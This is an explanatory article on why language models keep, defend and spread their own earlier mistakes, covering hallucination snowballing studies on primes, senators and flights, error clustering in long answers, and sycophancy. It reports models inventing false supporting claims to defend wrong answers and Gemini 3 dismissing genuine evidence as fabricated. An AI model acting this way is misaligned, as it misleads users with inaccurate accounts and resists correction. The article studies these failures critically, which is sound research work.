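# Why language models build on and defend their own earlier mistakes

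## How a model's earlier answers become part of its later input

Error persistence is the tendency of a large language model (the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) to keep a mistake it has already written. The model may defend the mistake with further false statements, carry it into later answers, or overlook it when asked to check. Many of these mistakes are hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact. Arithmetic errors and wrong guesses about what the user wants can also persist.

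In a public example from 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was trying out Google's Gemini 3 when it answered that the year was 2024. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, Karpathy supplied news articles and images of events from 2025, and the model replied that they were fabricated. Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". The model changed its answer only once it had access to live information from the web.

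Cases like this are hard to interpret. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* notes that Google had trained the model on data that ended in 2024, so the first wrong answer came from missing knowledge. The model may have kept refusing to accept 2025 because it had already said 2024, or its training data might have outweighed the articles in any case. To find out, someone would have to give the same articles to the model in a new conversation, before it had said anything about the date.

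### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. The surrounding software picks one (either the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. For a question $x$ and a reply made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole reply is

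$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_n \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}).$$

Everything to the right of the bar is the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next token, including its own earlier words. When the software draws $y_2$, the token $y_1$ is already a fixed part of the context, just as the user's question is. The model can later write that its first word was wrong, but it can't remove the word, and the correction has to be a probable continuation of a text that contains the error.

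Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 0.55 and "Yes" 0.45 as the first word of an answer, and then samples "No". The text now contains "No" but no record that the choice was nearly even. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) argue in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that once the model has answered Yes or No, the answer stays in the context, and a coherent explanation has to agree with it.

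Generating text word by word explains how an early error gets into the input, but not why the model so often continues in agreement with it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and that any probability distribution over whole texts can be written in the form above. A model that gave high probability to "No, wait, that's wrong" after a mistaken "No" would also fit the formula.

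### A conversation as one text

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, describes how the software turns a list of messages into one text. Each message has a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, or "system" for standing instructions. The software joins the messages, usually adding special markers that show where each turn begins or ends. These markers are a convention and vary between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they come from the same underlying model, and either would perform far worse with the wrong set.

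To get a reply, the software typically adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

An assistant turn is therefore text labeled as the assistant's, whether or not the model wrote it. Hugging Face documents a technique called prefilling, in which a developer writes the beginning of a reply and the model continues it mid-sentence. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use Claude, says that Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept a prefilled final turn. Developers can still supply earlier turns, however, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains where to put a turn from another company's model. Researchers use this freedom to test what changes when they write a mistake into the model's turn (an injected error) or replace its earlier replies and rerun the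 conversation (history editing).

The same arrangement serves as the model's memory between turns. OpenAI's *conversation state*, another developers' guide, calls each request "independent and stateless", so when a user asks a second question, the software sends the first question, the first reply and the new question together. OpenAI's service can assemble this history automatically, but the model still processes the old tokens, including its own replies, as input, and the company bills for them again.

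### What happens to the reasoning

The conversation history contains the model's answers but often very little about why it gave them. At each request the model works from the text it is given, so a consideration that shaped the first reply can influence the next one only if the text, old or new, brings it up again. For most of the time chat assistants have existed, the conversation history contained only the visible messages.

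Some newer assistants can catch a mistake before it reaches the user, because of how developers train them. In pretraining, a model learns the patterns of language from a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, predicts text and has no particular habit of answering questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example answers, people's preferences between answers, and rewards for good results. Some models, known as reasoning models, also learn to write long private working before they reply. According to Anthropic, Claude uses this working to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail.

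Whether a model's reasoning stays in its input on the next turn depends on the model. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 receive earlier questions and answers but not the reasoning behind them, while the GPT-5.6 models also receive whatever earlier reasoning is available. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and their successors keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, while older Anthropic models keep only the reasoning from the current turn. Even newer models can lose earlier reasoning. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so a conversation that moves from Fable to Opus continues without it. If a developer edits an earlier message, Anthropic's service may reject the request or discard the reasoning that came after the edit, which also complicates research that relies on editing a model's conversation history.

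When a model's earlier reasoning is left out of its later input, only the conclusion remains, without the alternatives and doubts that came before it. Keeping the reasoning preserves those, but it also preserves any bad argument that led to a mistake. It isn't obvious in advance which is better for catching errors.

### Ignorance, lost text and yielding to the user

Error persistence occurs when an earlier error affects a model's later answers by being in the context. A repeated wrong answer is not enough to establish this, because several other failures look much the same from outside. The most direct check is to run the same question with the earlier answer visible and with it hidden. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models hold to an answer more strongly when it is visible.

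The most common cause of a model's mistakes is that it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that training and testing encourage such guesses because a guess sometimes earns a point, while "I don't know" never does. A model that doesn't know the answer will probably be wrong the next time too, whether or not it can see its last guess.

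Repeating a question in a fresh conversation helps distinguish mistakes caused by ignorance from those caused by the model's earlier answers. GPT-4 told Zhang and colleagues that John P. Hale, a senator from New Hampshire, had attended the University of Pennsylvania. When asked in a separate session where Hale had studied, it rejected Pennsylvania and named Bowdoin. The model could produce the right fact, so ignorance doesn't explain the false claim.

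Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found the opposite pattern with short trivia questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still had 81 wrong answers after being asked once to answer again. Asking in a fresh chat corrected none of them, while supplying the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. These errors look more like gaps in knowledge than attachment to an earlier reply. When allowed to abstain, the model did so on 94% of these questions, which fits that explanation, but it also abstained on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly.

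If the experimenter repeats the question word for word in a fresh chat, and the software always picks the most probable token, the model will give the same answer even if it could have recognized the mistake. A question about the specific claim, like the one about Hale's university, is a better test of whether it can.

Some evidence of persistence doesn't require comparison with a fresh chat. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong attempt, a second model with access to the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to the same one or two options. Not knowing the answer can't explain this, since a model that was merely guessing should try another option after being told its choice was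 wrong. The evidence is less clear on the harder mathematics problems, because a model that can't carry out the suggested step also ends up wrong again.

Losing track of a long text is a different problem from error persistence. Every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens it can handle at once (128,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4o), and a service may cut text that goes beyond it. A model may also fail to use a passage still within the window. If a model fails because it has lost track of the text, the failure should get worse as the text grows and go away when someone repeats the forgotten fact just before the answer. Error persistence should continue despite that repetition, but it should shrink when the experimenter replaces the wrong reply with a correct one of the same length. That replacement would do little if length were the problem.

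*KEEPER* (2026), a work on AI agents that keep written notes as they act, describes an agent whose notes placed it in the bathroom and listed a metal pot with an unknown substance inside. A new observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The agent corrected the room but, in the same update, kept the claim about the pot. Both corrections came in the same observation, so distance in the input can hardly explain why only one took effect. The wrong room came back later in the episode, which shows that an error can return even after a successful correction. In *DERELAB* (2026), a test of how models revise conclusions, several models did not overlook a new piece of evidence and correctly labelled it as weakening a conclusion, but in the same turn they still answered that the conclusion followed.

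Giving in to a user's objection seems like the opposite of error persistence, since the model changes an answer it should have kept. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) calls a model's shift toward a user's mistaken and unsupported belief factual sycophancy. It judges a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is true. By the same standard, a model is not at fault for keeping its answer when a user objects without giving a reason.

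An experimenter needs two kinds of follow-up message to tell yielding from persistence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) calls them pressure messages and evidence messages. A pressure message expresses disagreement without adding information, as in "are you sure?", while an evidence message supplies something new, such as a reference note. A model yields when it changes a correct answer under pressure alone, and persists when it keeps a wrong answer despite good evidence.

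The same model can give up correct answers and keep wrong ones. In Tran's experiments, a bare "I think that's wrong" led models to waver on correct answers but almost never to fix wrong ones. Stating a specific answer had a large effect, as models adopted the correct answer when the user offered it and often adopted a plausible false one too. A model that accepts a correction may therefore only be repeating what the user said, so a careful test includes false corrections as well as true ones.

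### Four forms and three explanations

Error persistence takes four main forms, which differ in what happens after the first mistake:

- Defending: the model supports a wrong answer with further false claims, including claims it rejects when someone asks about them separately. Zhang and colleagues named this hallucination snowballing.
- Spreading: a false claim early in a long answer, or in an earlier turn, leads to more false claims later on.
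- Answering too early: the user's request arrives in pieces over several turns (a sharded conversation), and the model commits to an answer before it has all of them and then builds on it.
- Failing on review: the model checks its own answer and leaves the mistake standing.

There are three explanations for why models build on and defend their own mistakes. The transcript explanation is that a model continues whatever text is in its context, so an error should do the same damage whoever wrote it. The consistency-seeking explanation is that a model gives a claim extra weight because the model itself made it. The training explanation is that models seldom correct themselves because their training rarely included or rewarded it. All three could be true together, so the most useful experiments are those where they predict different results, such as moving the same mistake from the assistant's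 turn to the user's.

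## Hallucination snowballing: defending a claim the model can reject

In a 2023 test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not a prime number because it equals 13 × 745. But 13 × 745 is 9685, and 9677 is prime. When they asked GPT-4 in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, it answered no.

This counts as hallucination snowballing because the model makes a false claim to support an earlier error and rejects that claim in a fresh session. The second condition excludes false claims that come from missing knowledge. For example, GPT-4 falsely said that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. It repeated the claim in a fresh session and added that he graduated in 1917, so Zhang and colleagues did not count it as snowballing.

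### The 2023 experiment

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. They gave every question in a set the same right answer, so that a model that answered wrong would have to support its answer with a specific false claim.

- Primes: the model has to say whether a number is prime. All 500 are primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer is always yes. A model that says no should go on to offer factors.
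- Senators: the model has to say whether a certain state ever had a US senator who attended a certain college. The right answer is always no, and a model that says yes should name someone.
- Flights: the model reads a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, then has to say whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. The right answer is always no, and a model that says yes should describe a route containing a flight that isn't on the list.

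They put these questions to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 in April and May 2023, and later to Meta's open model Llama 2 70B. The software always picked the most probable token. The first token was "Yes" or "No" 98.4% of the time for ChatGPT and 95.7% for GPT-4. Whenever a model was wrong, it went on to justify its answer.

The researchers then tested recognition by asking the same model, in a new session, about the false claim in each wrong answer. For primes, they asked about each factor separately, as in "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" For senators, they asked whether the person had represented the state and whether he had attended the college. For flights, they supplied the list again and asked whether the invented flight was valid.

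| Model | Primes: wrong answers | Primes: false claims recognized | Senators: wrong answers | Senators: false claims recognized | Flights: wrong answers | Flights: false claims recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67.8% | 36.9% | 30.6% | 68.6% | 82.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 92.5% | 87.0% | 74.3% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.6% | 86.7% | 53.0% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 97.3% |

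Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false supporting claims, GPT-4 87% and Llama 2 94%. The averages hide a lot of variation. ChatGPT rejected nearly all of its invented flights but accepted most of its false factors, so on primes the majority of its errors weren't snowballing at all. (Its senator figure may also be slightly too high. The appendix gives it as 98 out of 153, which is 64.1%, not 68.6%.)

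### Why the first word is often wrong

Zhang and colleagues argue that these questions need several steps of reasoning, but a model that opens with "Yes" or "No" has only one step to decide. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Anything it works out while writing the explanation comes too late to change the first word.

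Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one such pass, at realistic numerical precision, can solve only problems in a class known as TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve using gates that count how many of their inputs are on. The circuit may get wider as the problem grows, within limits, but not deeper. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network is thought to need more depth as the network grows. If so, a model that answers in one word must be wrong about some large enough networks, however well developers train it.

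The step from the theorem to the questions about flights and primes relies on unproved conjectures. For primes, *A lower bound for primality*, by Allender, Saks and Shparlinski, proves that AC⁰[p] circuits cannot test primality, but AC⁰[p] is a weaker class than TC⁰, so the result does not settle whether TC⁰ circuits can.

A more serious problem is that the theorem is about large inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves say that a transformer might solve such problems easily when the input is small, and the snowballing paper concedes the point in a footnote. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, later worked out how many layers are enough to decide connectivity among $n$ points:

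$$18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

For 14 cities this gives 18 + 2 × 4 = 26 layers, fewer than the 80 in Llama 3.1 70B. However, the construction requires the input to list the connections as a table, followed by $n^3$ blank tokens (2,744 for 14 cities) as working space. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

The flight questions are easier than the general problem. Every list has two separate groups of seven cities and no route longer than two flights. Only one flight arrives at the destination, and only one arrives at the city before it, so two lookups can show that the starting city isn't on the way. The prime questions use numbers below 20,000, which take at most 34 trial divisions each to check. No division depends on the result of another, so a network could in principle do them in parallel. The senator questions mostly require recalling facts,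 and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

So the complexity argument shows that answering first must fail on some questions, but not that it had to fail on these 1,500. For questions of this size, what a model has learned probably matters more. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites earlier work in which leading language models were almost perfect on small networks, and other work in which the task became harder for transformers to learn as the networks grew.

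### Writing the steps first

If the model errs because it does too little computation before answering, letting it write out its working should help, because each token it writes becomes input for another pass through the layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of this theory, describe transformers that can write intermediate tokens as strictly more powerful than those that can't.

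Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question. GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9% and ChatGPT's from 60.1% to 9.4%, and neither model made any mistakes about senators. Llama 2's error rate stayed at about 67%. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) notes that its proofs of extra computing power in theory don't guarantee that a model has learned to use it.

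The abstract of the paper's 2024 version correctly says that snowballing persists with step-by-step prompting, but readers could miss that it becomes much rarer. With the original prompt, GPT-4 made 1,086 mistakes across the three sets that involved a claim it could reject separately. Step-by-step prompting reduced that number to 55, out of 58 mistakes in total, so the snowballing rate was still about 95%.

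The remaining cases show that a model can snowball even when it doesn't answer first. Partway through its working on one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of city E when there were only two. To match that count, it listed a third flight, from E to C, which doesn't exist and which it rejected in a separate session.

Step-by-step prompting did much worse when the researchers combined three problems in one question, for example by asking about three pairs of cities. GPT-4 got 56.9% of these wrong and ChatGPT 60.2%, and the models could reject the false claims in 78% and 67% of those cases. Reading through the outputs, Zhang and colleagues found the models committing to answers early again. (The figures for primes may need some caution. The paper's sample question asks whether any of 2171, 2843 and 1289 is not prime, supposedly a list of three primes, but 2171 is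 13 × 167.)

Writing the steps first gives the model more computation and also delays its answer, so the improvement alone can't show which of the two matters. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) happens to include a case that helps separate them. When asked to think step by step about whether 17077 is prime, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 first wrote "No", then worked through the steps and correctly concluded that the number is prime. It contradicted its wrong answer even though that answer was still in its context. Chen and colleagues say that this version tended to answer before reasoning, but they don't report how often the reasoning then contradicted the answer. Zhang and colleagues also saw GPT-4 admit a mistake and revise its answer in a small number of cases. Committing to a wrong answer early therefore makes a model more likely, perhaps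 much more likely, to defend it, but the model can still correct itself.

Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature, a setting that makes less probable tokens come up more often, barely lowered GPT-4's error rate, from 83.4% with no randomness to 81.7% at a temperature of 0.9. If most of the wrong first words had been only slightly more probable than the right ones, random sampling would have turned nearly half of them into right answers. The small change suggests that GPT-4 usually gave the wrong word a high probability, and that bad luck in sampling explains little of the error rate.

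They also tried beam search on Llama 2. This method keeps several candidate texts (ten here) and prefers the one that is most probable as a whole. In theory it could drop a text that starts with the wrong answer once the explanation becomes implausible. Errors on primes fell from 49.6% to 35.2%, but errors on senators rose from 53.0% to 73.0%, and the average didn't change.

### Did the model know all along?

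Zhang and colleagues write on their conference poster that the high recognition rates show that the models have the knowledge needed to realize that the claim is incorrect. This is reasonable if "have" means that the right question can elicit the knowledge. It is much less clear that the model used this knowledge, or could easily have used it, while writing its original answer.

One reason for doubt is that checking the supporting claim is easier than answering the original question. To reject a flight from K to G, a model only has to see that it isn't on the list, but to answer the original question, it has to search for a route. Rejecting the flight doesn't show that the model could have told there was no route, and rejecting 13 as a factor of 9677 doesn't show that it could have told that 9677 is prime.

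The fresh question also points the model directly to the doubtful claim, which nothing in the original conversation did. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, distinguish a model's capabilities from its behavior, since a model can have a capability and not show it in response to a particular prompt. On this view, GPT-4 could reject 13 × 745 in one context and produce it in another even if there were no single fact about what it "really" believed.

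For primes, a bias toward answering no could also explain the whole pattern. A model that tends to say no to any yes/no question about a number will deny that 9677 is prime, which counts as an error. In the new session, it will deny that 13 divides 9677, which counts as recognizing the error. The model would be scored as snowballing without having assessed either question.

Models of the time did tend to give the same answer whatever the number. Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime) to the same 500 primes, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 called almost all of the 1,000 numbers composite, so it got about half of them right. An earlier version of the study had used only the primes, which made the change from the March version of GPT-4 to the June version look like a collapse in mathematical ability. In response, Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composites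 without small factors and found that the March version called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite.

This objection is stronger against some results than others. ChatGPT accepted most of its false factors, so it had no general habit of saying no. In the senator and flight questions, the original error is a "yes" and the check requires a "no", so one fixed answer can't produce both. A new question about a single flight might still prompt a "no", and Zhang and colleagues describe no comparison with flights that were really on the list. A model that rejected every flight would have gotten a perfect recognition score. The senator questions partly guard against this because they also ask about something true. For example, GPT-4 correctly confirmed that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire before it rejected the claim that he attended the University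 of Pennsylvania.

The full text of the Hale answer partly supports and partly weakens the case for snowballing. GPT-4 first wrote, correctly, that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College, then added that he later attended Pennsylvania's law school, which would make its "Yes" true. The addition looks very much like a claim produced to fit the answer. But someone who went to Bowdoin and then to a law school elsewhere might well name Bowdoin as his alma mater, so the "no" in the fresh session doesn't clearly contradict the earlier claim.

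The experiment doesn't test whether the wrong answer caused the false claim. For primes, a simple test would be to ask GPT-4 in a fresh session to list any factors of 9677. If it still gave 13 × 745, the earlier "No" would not be the cause. If it gave no factors, the case for snowballing would be much stronger, but that result would fit the transcript, consistency-seeking and training explanations equally well.

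### Newer models

The latest direct rerun appears to be Zhang and colleagues' own, from March 2024. GPT-4's average error rate was 75.9%, somewhat lower than before, and it recognized 93.4% of its false claims. ChatGPT's error rate had risen to 88.6%. GPT-4 called 494 of the 500 primes composite and then rejected its own factors in 96.8% of those cases, but a general tendency to answer "no" would produce the same pattern. The flight and senator results are harder to explain this way. GPT-4 got 76.2% of the flight questions and 52.6% of the senator questions wrong, and it recognized 93.4% and 90.1% of the false claims, respectively.

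No one seems to have published the same test on models from 2025 or 2026, and recent work that sounds similar measures something else. *MM-Snowball* (2026) uses "snowballing" for conversations about images in which an attacker's question assumes something that isn't in the picture, and later questions build on it. *PHRBench* (2026) gave 18 models science and coding problems with either true or false background information. Accuracy averaged 7.7 percentage points lower with the false background, and GPT-5.2's fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. Models rarely both corrected the false statement and reached the right answer. So fairly recent models still build on bad text, but the researchers had written the errors into the questions, so the models weren't defending anything they had said. GPT-5.2's replies also averaged only about 45 tokens, which leaves little room for visible working.

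Models that reason before they reply should do much better on the original questions, because they can try the 34 divisions before answering "Yes" or "No". The same model could still snowball with its reasoning turned off, or if it settles on an answer early in its reasoning and then defends it. ChatGPT's invented flight from E to C was a small example of the second problem.

There is some evidence that errors persist within the reasoning itself. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) describes "flaw repetition", in which a model keeps repeating the same false sentence, in one case until it failed to give any valid answer. The study also found the opposite problem in a model that tentatively settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of a jazz band in its reasoning, then named Fred Hager in its answer. That model was wrong partly because its answer did not follow its reasoning.

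*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) counted how often models repeated key claims within a single chain of reasoning. They did so 7.1 times on average in chains that ended in a hallucination the model had not been given, despite frequent signs of hesitation and rechecking. The average was 6.6 in the control cases, where the reasoning contained hardly any false claims. Reasoning models seem to repeat their main claims about equally often whether or not they are true, so repetition by itself is weak evidence that a model is defending a mistake. Neither study tested whether the model would reject the false claims in a fresh session.

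## How false claims spread through long answers and later turns

The false claims that Zhang and colleagues studied defended a wrong answer, but errors can also spread without defending anything. The usual sign of this spread is that claims are false more often after a false claim than after a true one. If $U_j$ means that claim number $j$ is false and $S_j$ that it is true, the relative risk is

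$$RR = \frac{P(U_{j+1} \mid U_j)}{P(U_{j+1} \mid S_j)}.$$

A value of 1 means the previous claim makes no difference, and a value of 2 means claims are false twice as often after a false one.

Differences in difficulty between topics can produce a high relative risk on their own. Suppose a model writes about a famous person and an obscure one, making equally many claims about each. It gets 10% of the claims about the famous person wrong and 50% of those about the obscure one, and no claim affects any other. Overall, 43% of the claims that follow a false one are false, compared with 24% of those that follow a true one. The relative risk is 1.8 even though no error caused another. A false claim is a sign that the model is probably writing about the obscure person, so the next claim is more likely to be false too.

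False claims can also cluster within a single answer without causing one another. If a model starts with the facts it recalls most reliably and then moves on to details it recalls less reliably, the false claims will cluster near the end.

### Clusters of false claims

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured the relative risk in four Qwen3 models. These are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters, the numbers that training sets. The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters (0.6B) and the largest has 8 billion. Each model wrote long answers to prompts on up to 401 topics. Claude then split the answers into separate claims and searched the web for support. Chakrabarti counted a claim as false if Claude judged it unsupported.

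To reduce the effect of hard topics, Chakrabarti also calculated the relative risk using only answers that contained both true and false claims. For the 8B model, the relative risk fell from 2.85 to 1.71, so differences between answers explain a good part of the higher figure. The table shows the results for these mixed answers, with the last column calculated from the rounded rates.

| Qwen3 model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Relative risk | Difference |
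|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

Using only mixed answers doesn't fully solve the problem. In the example of the famous and the obscure person, with eight claims per answer, it would lower the relative risk from 1.8 to about 1.2, which is still above 1. It also doesn't account for the order of claims within an answer. Some of the remaining 1.71 may therefore not come from spread, and the figures don't show how much.

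### Are bigger models less reliable?

The 8B model in Chakrabarti's paper makes fewer false claims than the 0.6B model, although the abstract opens with the statement that bigger language models are less reliable. The rate of false claims falls from 74% to 29% after a true claim, and from 80% to 50% after a false one. The relative risk, which is the second rate divided by the first, still rises from 1.08 to 1.71 because the first rate falls faster.

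The ratio also has a ceiling that depends on how often a model is wrong. For the 0.6B model, the ceiling is about 1.35, because 74% of claims are already false after a true one and the rate can't exceed 100%. The pattern across models is different if we count true claims instead of false ones. A false claim lowers the chance that the next claim is true by a relative 23% in the 0.6B model, 38% in the 1.7B model, 34% in the 4B model and 30% in the 8B model, so by this measure the effect gets weaker from 1.7B upward. The difference in percentage points grows between the two smallest models and then stays about the same.

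Chakrabarti repeated the measurement on 32 prompts with the software always choosing the most probable token. The relative risk was 2.14 for the 4B model, 1.66 for the 8B model and 1.79 for the 14B model. The sample is small, but these results give little support to the idea that the risk rises steadily with model size. The clusters of false claims still appeared, so they don't depend on random sampling.

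The paper's 39-fold increase comes from a different measure, the rise in the share of false claims between the start and end of an answer. Chakrabarti estimated this rise for 11 models of up to 32B parameters from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families. On biographies, it was 5.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and 229.6% for Qwen3-32B, relative to each model's starting rate. In absolute terms, the smaller model went from about 90% false to about 95%, and the larger one from about 14% to about 45%. The larger model was therefore still far more accurate at the end of its answers than the smaller one was at the start.

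The larger model's answers get worse by about 31 percentage points, compared with 5 for the smaller one, so a reader who checks the first few claims of a larger model's answer and finds them correct may trust the rest too much. But the pattern isn't universal. In the OLMo family, the estimated increase on biographies was smaller for the 32B model than for the 7B one, although the 32B estimate is very uncertain.

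All 11 models answered without any private reasoning first. The results may not hold for reasoning models or for the much larger models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

### Planting a false claim

A more direct way to test for spread is to change an early claim and see what happens to the later ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write biographies, then changed facts in the first sentence. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. GPT-4o then continued from both the original and the altered sentence.

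The change lowered the accuracy of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, but had almost no effect on the accuracy of the rest. The second sentence was 92.0% accurate with the original opening and 91.5% with the altered one. For all the text after the first sentence, the figures were 90.8% and 91.2%, respectively.

This is good evidence against the idea that any early error damages the rest of an answer, but weaker evidence against spread in general. A wrong date of birth has little bearing on the rest of a biography, while a wrong profession or a mistaken identity might affect every later sentence. Most facts in the altered opening were also still correct. GPT-4o gave slightly fewer facts after the altered opening (58.6 on average, compared with 60.4), so it may have left out some details it would have gotten wrong.

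Zhao and colleagues also measured the correlation between one claim being false and the next being false, and found it to be about 0.1. Between claims further apart, it was close to zero. They call the effect weak and short-lived, which seems to contradict Chakrabarti, but the two results are closer than they look. If a share $p$ of all claims is false and the correlation between neighboring claims is $r$, then

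$$P(U_{j+1}\mid U_j) = p + r(1-p), \qquad P(U_{j+1}\mid S_j) = p(1-r).$$

About 9% of the claims in GPT-4o's longer biographies were false. With $p = 0.09$ and a weak correlation of $r = 0.1$, a claim is false about 18% of the time after a false claim and 8% of the time after a true one, so the relative risk is about 2.2. The same correlation would give a relative risk of only about 1.2 in a model that was wrong half the time. This is another reason not to compare models of different accuracy by relative risk alone.

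If early errors do little harm, something else must make longer answers less accurate. GPT-4o's biographies were 94.5% accurate at around 100 words and 90.5% at around 500. Zhao and colleagues first tested whether the amount of earlier text caused this drop. They asked for a section on the person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. The career section was about 92% accurate whether the early-life section had 100 words or 400.

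They then tested whether the model was running out of facts it could recall reliably. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts. Splitting the answer between two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, for example from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career. Both versions had the same total length, so the second 200 words on a topic probably contain facts the model recalls less reliably. This would also make false claims cluster late in an answer, as they do in Chakrabarti's data, even if no false claim caused another.

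### Disagreement with a stronger model

Chakrabarti favors a different explanation, in which the model happens to pick a bad token and then has to continue from it. To study this, the paper compares each model with a larger one, called the oracle. For a possible next token $x$, let $p_M(x)$ be the probability that the model gives it and $p_O(x)$ the probability that the oracle gives it after the same text. Their disagreement about that token is

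$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x).$$

This is positive if the model gives the token more probability than the oracle does. Squaring $\delta$ and averaging over the tokens the model might choose, weighted by $p_M$, gives a measure of total disagreement with two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathrm{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_O)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta].$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\delta$, and Chakrabarti calls the square of this average the bias term. The variance $\mathrm{Var}[\delta]$, which the paper calls risk, measures how much $\delta$ differs across possible tokens.

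For example, suppose the next word is a birthplace. The model gives Paris and Lyon a probability of 0.5 each, while the oracle gives Paris 0.9 and Lyon 0.1. Using natural logarithms, $\delta$ is −0.59 for Paris and 1.61 for Lyon. The average is 0.51, so the bias term is 0.26, and the variance is 1.21. Most of the disagreement is in the variance because $\delta$ depends heavily on which city the model picks.

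As models get bigger, the variance makes up more of the total, rising from 31% for Qwen3-1.7B to 49% for Qwen3-14B. Both the variance and the bias term shrink, but the bias term shrinks faster, so, as with the relative risk, the increase doesn't mean that the problem grows. The oracle isn't always right either, so $\delta$ measures disagreement between two models, not error.

Chakrabarti then tested whether reducing the variance would reduce false claims. The oracle ran alongside the model, and the software stepped in wherever the oracle strongly favored a token that the model underrated. Over the next two tokens, it replaced the model's probabilities with

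$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\,\delta(x)}.$$

Here $\mu$, the average of $\delta$, is the KL divergence. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the formula lowers the probability of tokens whose $\delta$ is far from that average, and $\nu$ keeps the average unchanged. So the method reduces the variance without moving the model closer to the oracle on average.

Across six models, this lowered the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. The answers stayed about the same length, and the number of claims changed by less than 10%. Increasing the variance brought no such improvement in the four Qwen3 and OLMo models. (In the two Llama models, a limit in the software turned the intended increase into a reduction, so they provide no comparison.)

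Chakrabarti acknowledges that these figures are best seen as an upper limit. The tests on Qwen3 and OLMo used only about 20 starting answers per model, and for each model the paper reports the best of several settings, chosen after seeing the results. The method also needs a stronger model at every step, and someone who has a stronger model could ask it to write the answer instead.

A more basic problem with using this as evidence of spread is that the first false claim stays in the context with or without the intervention. The intervention only changes how the software picks later tokens, with help from another model that probably has more factual knowledge. The experiment shows that the model could have avoided many of its later false claims, but not that the first one caused them.

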